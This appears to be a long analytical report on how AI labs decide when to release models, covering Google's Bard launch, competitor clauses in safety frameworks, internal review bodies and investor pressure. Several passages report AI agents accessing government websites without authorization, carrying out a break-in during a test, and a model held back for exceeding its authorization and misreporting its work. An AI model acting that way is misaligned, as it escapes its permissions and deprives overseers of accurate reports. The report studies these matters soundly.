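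*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account of how Google's release standards changed. It is based on interviews with 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Google scored products on several measures of readiness for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that a product still needed 100% on measures such as child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Employees said the leadership had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

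Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares then fell. Staff were unhappy too. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which draws on CNBC's reporting, describes a meeting on 2 March at which one worker called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, pointed out that Google was still testing Bard and had not yet released it.

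Some of the people testing Bard objected. In February an employee urged colleagues not to launch it, calling it "worse than useless" in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. One tester reported that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another reported that its advice on scuba diving could kill. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

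Gennai gave a different account of who made the decision. She said she added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Her account does not change the fact that the reviewers had objected and Google launched anyway. Some staff told Bloomberg that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The people who talk to reporters about a rushed product are also likely to be those who opposed it.

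Google kept up the pace after the launch. The Information reports that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", so that a legal review of a new feature could start and finish in a day, and a feature took a week to prepare instead of a quarter. A one-day legal review might be adequate for a small feature, but a week seems too short to study a new feature's effects on users.

### What the record can settle about motive

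Pichai gave his own explanation in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that LaMDA was an early version of ChatGPT, but that Google had no complete version trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to favor the kind they prefer. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not have released it then. He added that Google's experience with search had perhaps given it a higher standard for product quality.

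The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents Google's delay as a choice of safety over speed. But Pichai also said that the promise of a chatbot had not been entirely obvious in 2022, and that Google may have missed a signal from programming, where successive models were improving more visibly. A company that underestimates a product has little reason to rush its release, whatever its safety standards.

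Other accounts emphasize money and embarrassment. Fox Business reported in early 2023 that years of controversy had made executives wary that public demonstrations might harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and now runs Microsoft's AI division, recalls that about half of his colleagues doubted LaMDA would ever be safe and thought it would undermine search (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*).

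Nemade blamed Google's delay on public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into praising Hitler in 2016. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. Brin said Google had invested too little and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

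These witnesses have their own reasons for telling the story as they do. Pichai is defending his record, Suleyman works for a competitor, and Nemade managed the product that Google refused to release. Their explanations are also compatible, because a toxic chatbot would have hurt users, embarrassed Google and put people off its search engine. Any of these concerns could explain Google's refusals before ChatGPT.

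Within weeks of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, Google was prepared to accept lower scores on fairness, and within four months it released Bard over its reviewers' objections. The launch did not make Google's model less toxic, so at least part of Google's earlier caution must have depended on the absence of a serious competitor. How large a part is unclear, because Google was also improving its models and adding safeguards during those months. To tell how much of the change came from a better chatbot and how much from a lower standard, outsiders would need Google's internal scores for LaMDA and Bard on the same tests.

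There is strong evidence that reputational risk was one motive, because Dean cited it to staff before anyone knew how large ChatGPT would become. The evidence on search revenue is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed insiders and later recollections. None of this evidence can show whether executives would have protected users if Google had nothing to gain from it.

### Established companies that did not wait

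Other large companies released chatbots with less hesitation. Meta launched BlenderBot in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and kept it online after it made racist comments. In November it released Galactica, a tool for summarizing scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. At the time, Meta required staff to answer questions about how people might misinterpret their work, and public relations staff reviewed some projects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot had bored the public because Meta made it safe. Neither release was a response to ChatGPT, so Meta's fame and its reviews for bad publicity had not been enough to keep it from releasing a poor product.

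Microsoft's record fits even less well with the idea that embarrassment makes companies cautious. Microsoft had shut down its own chatbot, Tay, less than a day after releasing it. Seven years later, it added a chatbot to its search engine before Google did. When early users of the new Bing reported disturbing conversations and false answers, Microsoft limited the length of chats. Tay's failure seems to have restrained Google more than Microsoft.

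A plausible reason is that the two companies had different positions in search. Google earned most of its money from search and had little to gain from changing how it worked. Microsoft was far behind and could win customers by changing it. The companies' size and age would not have predicted which moved first.

### Why a rival's launch changes the decision

Under the release rule, the hypothetical trillion-dollar company waited because releasing early would gain it only $0.3 billion, while waiting was worth $1 billion (5% of a $20 billion loss).

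Suppose a rival now launches a similar product. The company can no longer be first, but it would lose customers to the rival every month it delayed, so releasing now lets it avoid that loss. If the avoided loss rises to $2 billion, the company releases, because even testing that removed the whole 10% chance of failure would be worth only $2 billion and would leave the company no better off.

The rival's launch may also reduce the blame for a failure. If people have already seen one chatbot invent facts, they may be less shocked when a second one does. The table shows how the two effects combine if testing cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. The figures are again invented.

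| Situation | Gain from releasing now | Company's loss from a failure | Value of waiting | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has launched | $0.3 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Rival threatens the main business | $2 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Rival takes a few customers | $0.7 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Rival makes failures look normal | $0.3 billion | $12 billion | $0.6 billion | Wait |
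| Rival does both of these | $0.7 billion | $12 billion | $0.6 billion | Release |

In the last row, the company releases the model, although neither change alone would have led it to do so. The model is as likely to fail as before the rival's launch, and a failure would harm users just as much.

Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team whose departure followed a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, gave nearly the same explanation for Google's behavior. She said in a *Washington Post* article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that it might now see ChatGPT as a threat to its main business and take the risk.

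There is less evidence that being second reduces blame. Google's leaders evidently hoped it would when they called new products experiments. But one Google employee thought the public was forgiving OpenAI because it was new and had "fewer sins to pay for", an excuse Google didn't have. Investors did not seem lenient about Bard's error either, although fear of Microsoft may explain much of their reaction. A rival's launch can even make a company more cautious if it goes badly enough, as Microsoft's launch of Tay did at Google.

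OpenAI came under the same pressure in December 2025, when Altman declared his own "code red" in a memo to staff about Google's new model, Gemini 3 (Fortune, 2025). He promised that within a week OpenAI would release a reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. OpenAI must have trained that model before he wrote the memo, so the deadline alone does not show that it cut testing short. But ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, and OpenAI was reacting to a threat to its main business, much as Google had three years earlier.

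### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Some labs' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards in response to what other developers do. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond some baseline. If the baseline includes a rival's poorly protected model, another poorly protected model may appear to add little risk.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the 13 organizations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives the terms four of them used at the time. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

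| Lab | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a model with a dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI rigorously confirms this, judges that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the other developer | Publicly acknowledge the change and share information to support the claim |
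| Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | None beyond the trigger; Anthropic reasons that its own added risk would be small | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None stated; Google says its recommended security levels "may be adjusted" | None |
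| Meta | No separate trigger; a model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it | None stated | None |

Meta's version may be the most permissive, because it is part of how Meta defines danger. If a rival's model already makes a catastrophe possible, Meta could conclude that its own model is not essential to that catastrophe and so is not critical. Meta would not have to announce an exception, because its rules would never have applied. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta uses the definition in practice.

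Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves more room over time to loosen safeguards in response to rivals. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. By October 2024, it could do so if a rival was close to a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no clause about rivals. It added one in April 2025, two years after Altman had criticized Google for accepting more risk. The clause does not strictly break his promise, because it forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, but it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on a competitor's. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way. In February 2025, it said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still said its security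 recommendations would work only if the whole field followed them.

The two labs that began as startups attached more duties to their clauses than the two established companies did. This runs against the assumption that larger, older companies bind themselves more strictly, but four documents are a small sample, and a written duty is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

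Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

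The older policy made strict safeguards the default and let Anthropic relax them if a rival was careless. The new policy reverses this for the industry recommendations, which Anthropic promises to follow where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Some protections do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It has also promised to publish externally reviewed reports on its models' risks, and to publish safety goals and grade itself on them publicly, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

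Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer). Others disputed how much had changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity argued that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself. One reader discussing the post on the forum LessWrong granted that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly mention pausing alone, but thought it odd to read an exception for rivals' behavior into a promise to delay "if needed".

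The new policy still lets Anthropic stop development whenever it thinks this appropriate, as the company clarified in April after readers raised questions (Anthropic (2026)). But a company hardly needs a policy to have that freedom. The old pledge was useful to outsiders because they could hold Anthropic to it when a pause became expensive.

### A lone pause or a general retreat

Anthropic defends the change with a collective-action argument. If a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the field. Stopping could therefore make the world less safe. OpenAI argues more narrowly that a rival's model without safeguards limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the danger.

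The narrower argument works best for deliberate misuse. If anyone can download a capable model with no safeguards, refusing a dangerous request on a hosted service may only send the user elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that this assumes the person knows about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two models together. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because models with different strengths can help with different parts of the same attack.

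The argument that a release adds little risk once a rival has launched a similar model works badly for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives harmful health advice, a second company that lowers its safeguards exposes its own users to the same harm. Risks also add up for loss of control. If each poorly protected model carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total chance would be almost 2% with two models and nearly 10% with ten, even though each company could honestly call its own contribution small.

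A company must also correctly judge how capable its rival's model is and how good the safeguards are. This is hard because developers keep some safeguards secret and struggle to measure even their own. Competitive pressure gives the company a reason to underrate the rival's safeguards. Outside tests found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, but they could not show whether OpenAI's safeguards justified releasing GPT-5.5.

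The critics' strongest point is that one careless developer could lead many companies to invoke their clauses at once, so that the least responsible lab sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer should limit how far its safeguards fall, but only if it rates the other developer's safeguards correctly. Suppose labs A and B have both made that promise, and both have safeguards that deserve 8 out of 10. A mistakenly scores B at 5 and cuts its own safeguards to 6. B correctly scores A at 6 and cuts its own to 7. If A keeps underrating B by three points, it can cut again to 5, and B can follow to 6. Both labs keep their promise as they understand it, but both end up with weaker safeguards, even though neither began by being careless.

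A company that relaxes its safeguards may also find it harder to defend itself in court, because it has already acknowledged the risk in writing. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy to a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines. Some courts hold every mine liable, even though precautions at any one of them would not have prevented the disease. By the same reasoning, a company could have a poor defense if it argues that a rival was already taking the same risk.

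The events of 2026 support part of each argument. Anthropic held back Mythos, but OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which brought that level of hacking ability to the market. Holding back its strongest model did not stop Anthropic from listing successfully in November. Later that month it chose to delay training its next model, although its policy no longer pledged a pause. Six weeks is too short to show whether a careful lab could stop for a year and keep its market position.

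## How models are reviewed inside each kind of lab

Google's reviewers could object to Bard in 2023, but senior leaders decided to launch it. A review protects the public only if its findings can change or stop a release, so it matters who can overrule the reviewers as well as what they test. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from the companies, which describe how review should work but seldom report its failures.

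### A Gemini model's route to release

Google reviews its models separately from the products it builds on them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a body called the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while other forums and risk experts review the applications. For the most dangerous capabilities, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out these steps:

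1. Staff test the model against "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. An alert threshold is meant to warn staff before a model reaches the level.
2. If the model reaches a level, staff add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests and monitoring accounts for misuse. They then test how easily an attacker could get around them.
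3. Staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether it is acceptable. Google releases the model to outsiders only after this approval.

Google doesn't identify the governance function. It may be the Launch Review forum, but the framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a committee or job title. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the section for being thin and the framework for relying on internal judgment. Google's published outlines also don't include a way for a team to appeal a refusal or for a reviewer to appeal an approval.

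Under its framework, Google may skip the full capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. The framework requires safeguards against misuse before Google releases a model to outsiders, but not before it uses the model internally. Reviewers may also count a rival's poorly protected model in favor of a release, as under a competitor clause.

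The tests are extensive. Before launching Gemini 3, Google had staff attack the model, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research. It then published its reasons for judging the model safe to release. One Google team that looks for harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

Google also has an older review process, which applies its AI principles. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. They weigh benefits against harms, consult specialists in areas such as privacy, and treat past decisions as precedents. If a decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it. A review can end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal, according to Google's *An update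 on our work in responsible innovation*.

Reviewers of this kind have influenced decisions to hold models back. Google explains in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that it did not release Imagen, which generates images from text, partly because the model tended to give people lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. At first Google barred even its own staff from generating pictures of people, which disappointed them, especially because rivals' models allowed it. Prompted by the reviewers' objection, researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that a filter could catch realistic ones, and narrowed the ban to photorealistic faces.

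### Microsoft's sensitive uses and Meta's questionnaires

At Microsoft, a product team begins by answering a few factual questions. The answers automatically determine which safety requirements apply, so the team doesn't have to judge the overall risk itself. The team must also notify the Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse of the product could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
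- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, for example through cameras that identify people in public places

Microsoft calls these cases sensitive uses. A specialist team advises on tests and sets requirements that often go beyond the company's standard ones. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes one example, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers worried that it would mention findings the radiologist had not made. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve every draft before it could enter a patient's record.

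Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how a team tested the image generator MAI-Image-1. The team first tried the model without filters and got some harmful images. It then turned on filters for requests and images, tested the filtered version with its own collection of hostile requests, and added detectors for borderline cases that had slipped through. It repeated the process with a public benchmark. Finally, the team found that the model sometimes added children that the user hadn't asked for, such as in a scene of people on a trampoline. So it made the filter stricter, knowing that this would also block some harmless images.

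From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. It also handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar automation. Microsoft gives no refusal rate or typical duration with these counts, so they don't show how strict the reviews were.

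Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which oversees the program, meets quarterly under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, with corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions. These executives have enough authority to make a product team comply, but they are also accountable for sales lost to a delay.

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks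 to young people.

Automation could help if it frees specialists from trivial cases, which is also the purpose of Microsoft's routing. But the questionnaire relies on what the product team knows about the product. If engineers don't realize that a feature could harm teenagers, their answers may send it down the low-risk route, and no specialist will see the mistake. Meta could measure how often this happens by having people recheck a random sample of automated approvals.

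### Review at labs that began as startups

OpenAI has an internal committee for dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, staff report to the group on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board of directors can reverse it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven experts assess nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index criticizes the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the company's advisory group and recommends removing that power. It also finds it unclear which internal body at Google could halt a release independently of executives. OpenAI's weakness is easier to see because the company has explained who advises and who decides, but outsiders can't tell whether Google's arrangement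 is stronger or weaker than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also told the institute that its staff had used the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. That order matters more since the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents carried it out from inside a test.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees its safety policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Neither the board nor the trust had to approve the release. Anthropic has also committed to having outsiders check whether it follows its procedures, which Future of Life Institute reviewers counted in its favor. A single named officer is easier to hold responsible than a committee,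 but someone who works for the chief executive may find it hard to block a launch that the chief executive wants.

The institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The company has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities but has no procedure linking them to release decisions, so even accurate test results could have no effect on what it sells.

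Some labs of each kind have published a safety framework, and some have not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Microsoft and Amazon as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba, an established company, has not published one, and neither have Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which began as startups. The following table shows what the labs have disclosed about the power to block a release.

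| Lab | Who reviews or advises | Who can block a release | Who can overrule a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with some outside testers | Launch Review forum | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and its specialist team | Not clearly disclosed; reviewers can impose requirements | Not disclosed; the Responsible AI Council oversees the program |
| Meta | Internal reviewers | Senior leaders | No one named; the board has no stated power over releases |
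| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, on the group's advice, and the board | Leadership can override the group; the board can reverse leadership |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Internal testers, with outside reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | No one named; the board and trust are informed |
| xAI | No oversight body named | No one named | No one named |
| Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No published framework | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

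No lab in the table is known to give its reviewers a veto that executives can't overturn. The lack of such a veto can matter more than the quality of the tests. In a hypothetical lab, tests catch 90% of dangerous models, reviewers object to 80% of those caught, and executives overrule half of the objections, so the lab stops 36% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Perfect tests would raise that figure only to 40%. If executives overruled a quarter of the objections instead, it would rise to 54% with the original tests.

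Executives are sometimes right to overrule reviewers. A reviewer who is blamed for failures but not credited for useful products has a reason to object too often. Google asked its reviewers to allow for this by also considering the harm of not launching, for instance when a medical tool could help doctors diagnose disease. A fair compromise would let executives overrule an objection but require them to send the board their written reasons, so that directors could see how often it happens.

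Reviewers who lose an argument can also complain through a whistleblowing channel. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. A written policy may not help employees much. The institute's reviewers noted that Meta had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticizing it, and cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

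### Two models held back in 2026

Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model missed internal coding goals, according to *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* (Pal, July 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior.

Outsiders learn little about how careful a lab is from a delayed release unless they know the reason for the delay. Suppose weak performance delays 30% of releases at every lab, and safety concerns delay another 10% at careful labs and none at careless ones. If an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind, seeing it delay a model raises the chance that it is careful only from 50% to 57% (40 ÷ 70). Learning that safety caused the delay raises the chance to 100% in this simplified case.

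The reported facts about Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay show that Google has standards for performance. They don't show that Google is careless about safety. Its safety staff may have used the extra weeks well, though no one has reported that they did.

OpenAI publicly explained why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but fell short on authorization and on reporting its work.

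These faults are closely related. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it may also treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. If it then describes its actions inaccurately, the user may not find out. Waiting was a sacrifice for OpenAI because the model had improved in a way customers would value.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company was already under scrutiny. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Reputational risk may have worked as the theory predicts,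 by making caution less harmful to the company than another incident.

OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or leadership reached it alone. If the group advised a block and leadership accepted it, that would be evidence that the review works under pressure. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Outsiders could judge the earlier decision better if OpenAI published both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

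### How review fails in large companies

The best account of internal review from people who do the work comes from interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023). Of the 25 people interviewed, 21 worked on responsible AI and four elsewhere in machine learning. Most worked, or had worked, at technology companies. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. They disguised the names of participants and their employers.

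Product teams often consulted the ethics staff too late, sometimes after training a model and shortly before launch, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because they could still influence what the team built. Several described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature, which is very hard to recommend to a team that has already built the model.

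The ethics staff also lacked the power to insist. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to please investors. One former engineer said that no vice president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Staff therefore relied on persuasion, and some avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help improve the product. This worked with sympathetic teams, but other teams could ignore the ethics staff.

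Performance targets made the imbalance worse. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, while the harm a product might do was uncertain and hard to count. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. The company applied the release rule unevenly, because it could measure the gain from acting now but wanted proof of the future loss.

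Even when staff had measurements, they still had to decide what score was good enough. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and the staff often had no answer. Google's reviewers heard the same two figures before Bard's launch. A precise target makes a review faster, but someone still has to justify accepting the remaining failures.

Reorganizations then broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to learn what earlier teams had tried. Companies reorganize to respond faster to changing priorities, but an ethics specialist who spent a year earning an engineering manager's trust may have to start again with someone else.

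As a result, individuals took risks that the company should have taken on. One man left a job in which he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if the team resented it. Women and people of color described additional pressure, and several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

The people who worked with these reviewers often knew little about them. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team where they worked. Only one of the six who replied had. A director at another company said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias. Six replies are too few to show how common this lack of awareness is, but the director's answer shows how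 a company can wrongly assume its products have few problems when no one has reviewed them.

The study's participants may not be typical, because many of the more than 150 people asked for an interview refused due to confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who took part mostly discussed fairness in ordinary products, and the interviews predate the current tests for hacking and weapons. Their companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, so the study can't show whether small labs do any better. A startup may have fewer layers of management between a worried researcher and the chief executive, but it may also have nobody responsible for assessing risks.

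### What scale makes possible

A minority of participants described a formal process that worked better. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of each project, and any product marked as sensitive needed a committee's approval. One person said this caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. Microsoft has a similar process. It addresses two of the failures above, because a compulsory early assessment makes late consultation less likely and a committee with the power to approve products doesn't have to depend on personal friendships.

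Reviewers at large companies also have more past cases to learn from. By 2022 Google had conducted thousands of AI principles reviews, and its reviewers could compare a new product with earlier ones. Written decisions remain available when staff leave or a company reorganizes. A lab that releases a few models a year has far fewer cases to learn from, even if each one is more important.

Large companies can also afford specialists. Google had more than 200 people working full time on responsible AI practices in 2022. Microsoft's sensitive-use team includes lawyers, engineers, security experts and social scientists. Over the last year, Microsoft also worked with 18 outside firms and government institutes on testing. A company of 30 people could not employ a specialist in each of these fields.

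Specialists find problems that ordinary users might never notice. Microsoft's testers found that Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred traits such as personality or country of origin from a speaker's voice in 27% of test requests. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. But Microsoft published the model for anyone to download, so the protection depends on other developers keeping the instruction.

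These advantages belong to companies with money and experience, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have plenty of both. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered OpenAI's risk tests the broadest of any company's, including Google's. There is therefore good reason to worry about a new lab with a powerful model and few staff, but Google's scale is a poor reason to expect it to review a model better than OpenAI does. Many of Microsoft's cases are business applications, and experience with hospital software may not help much in judging whether a model could break into a power company's network.

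### The White House accord

Governments have begun asking both kinds of lab for the same internal controls. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

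Neither deadline had arrived by 5 December 2026. Their order is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could start by checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. That would be a much harder test for Anthropic, which has made detailed commitments, than for xAI, whose thresholds have no stated consequences.

The commitments should still have the most effect on the companies that have disclosed least. xAI would need a safety team that outsiders can identify, and Google would have to show an auditor who approves a release. But an auditor who examines decisions afterwards can't stop a launch, and a safety team may have no more power than the reviewers who objected to Bard. The standards due in January could address this by requiring companies to name who can block a release and to record every time someone overrules that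 person.

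## How venture funding and stock market listing affect release speed

An executive who can overrule a safety reviewer also has to satisfy whoever finances the company. At Google, these are shareholders in a business that earns most of its money from advertising. At a young lab, they are usually venture capital firms, which buy stakes in private companies. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, now has to satisfy stock market investors as well.

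### Why venture money sets a fast pace

A startup spends its investors' money long before it makes a profit, so its remaining cash sets a deadline. Suppose a lab has $30 million and spends $2.5 million a month, which gives it a year. If raising more money takes four months, the lab has eight months to produce something investors will fund, and three months of safety testing would use more than a third of that time. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing research on AI startups, notes that ethics work can delay a product, and with it a funding round, when a company is already short of cash.

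How much investors pay in an AI company's next funding round depends on how fast it is growing and what its newest model can do, even for the largest labs. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, each new capability can help justify a funding round, a deal for computing power or a stock market listing.

Venture investors can also tolerate failure better than founders can, because a few huge successes pay for the many companies that return little. For example, a fund might put $10 million into each of 20 startups. If a startup works carefully, the fund's stake has a 30% chance of becoming worth $50 million and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of $15 million. If the startup rushes, the chance of success falls to 6%, but the stake would then be worth $400 million, for an average of $24 million. The fund therefore prefers that its startups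 rush. With 20 such bets, it has a 71% chance of at least one big win, while each founder has a 94% chance of ending up with nothing.

If a rushed product harms strangers, the fund can lose no more than the $10 million it invested, so it has as little reason to worry about very large harms as the judgment-proof company it owns. A startup also has no search engine or office software business whose customers a bad chatbot could drive away.

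The risk of running out of money better explains release speed at a company with a year's cash than at the biggest labs. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz. It could have tested a model for years without running out of money. If investors push a lab like this to release faster, the pressure comes from the growth they expect.

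### Surveys and interviews at ordinary startups

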